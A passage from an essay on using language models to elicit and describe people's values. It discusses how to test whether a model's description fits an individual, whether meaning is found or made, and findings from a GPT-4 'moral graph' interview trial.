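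The researchers would learn more by giving the woman several descriptions of her visits, including one that a model wrote from her own account and one that it wrote from another villager's. If she couldn't tell which was hers, the model would have captured the village's ideas about visiting graves and little about her. She could also say in advance what would count as letting her father down, and the researchers could check whether the model's description led to the same answers. Even then she might be mistaken about herself, so they would want to see what she did when one of those things happened.

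### Finding a meaning or making one

All these methods assume there is something for the person's account to get right. Kommers and colleagues quote a common view in the humanities that people make meaning as well as find it. They cite evidence that people rate the same events as more or less meaningful depending on the story the events appear in. They also take seriously the philosopher Karen Barad's objection that making something legible to a system changes it. A platform that measures what its users prefer also supplies the categories in which they can prefer things. A system for describing meanings might in time lead people to have the sort of meanings it can describe.

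In the moral graph trial, participants said the interview had left them with a clearer idea of what was important to them. They may have discovered something that had guided them all along, or GPT-4 may have offered them an attractive phrase, and it would be hard to tell which. Seventy per cent also said they had learned something about other people's values, which they did partly by reading stories that GPT-4 had made up.

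Taylor wouldn't see this as a reason to stop asking, because he expects a good interpretation to change the person it describes. If the woman reads "keeping faith" on a card and realises that this is what she has been trying to do, she may start to visit in a different spirit. An account can change a person and still be better than the one it replaced. But a bad account could change her too, so her agreeing with it, and even acting on it, isn't enough to show that it was true of her before.

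Interviewers can take some precautions. They could write down and keep what she says before they suggest any wording. They could also offer her an equally attractive rival description, then return a few months later to ask which of the two she still recognised. If she had forgotten both and was describing the promise in her original words, they would have good reason to prefer those words to the card.
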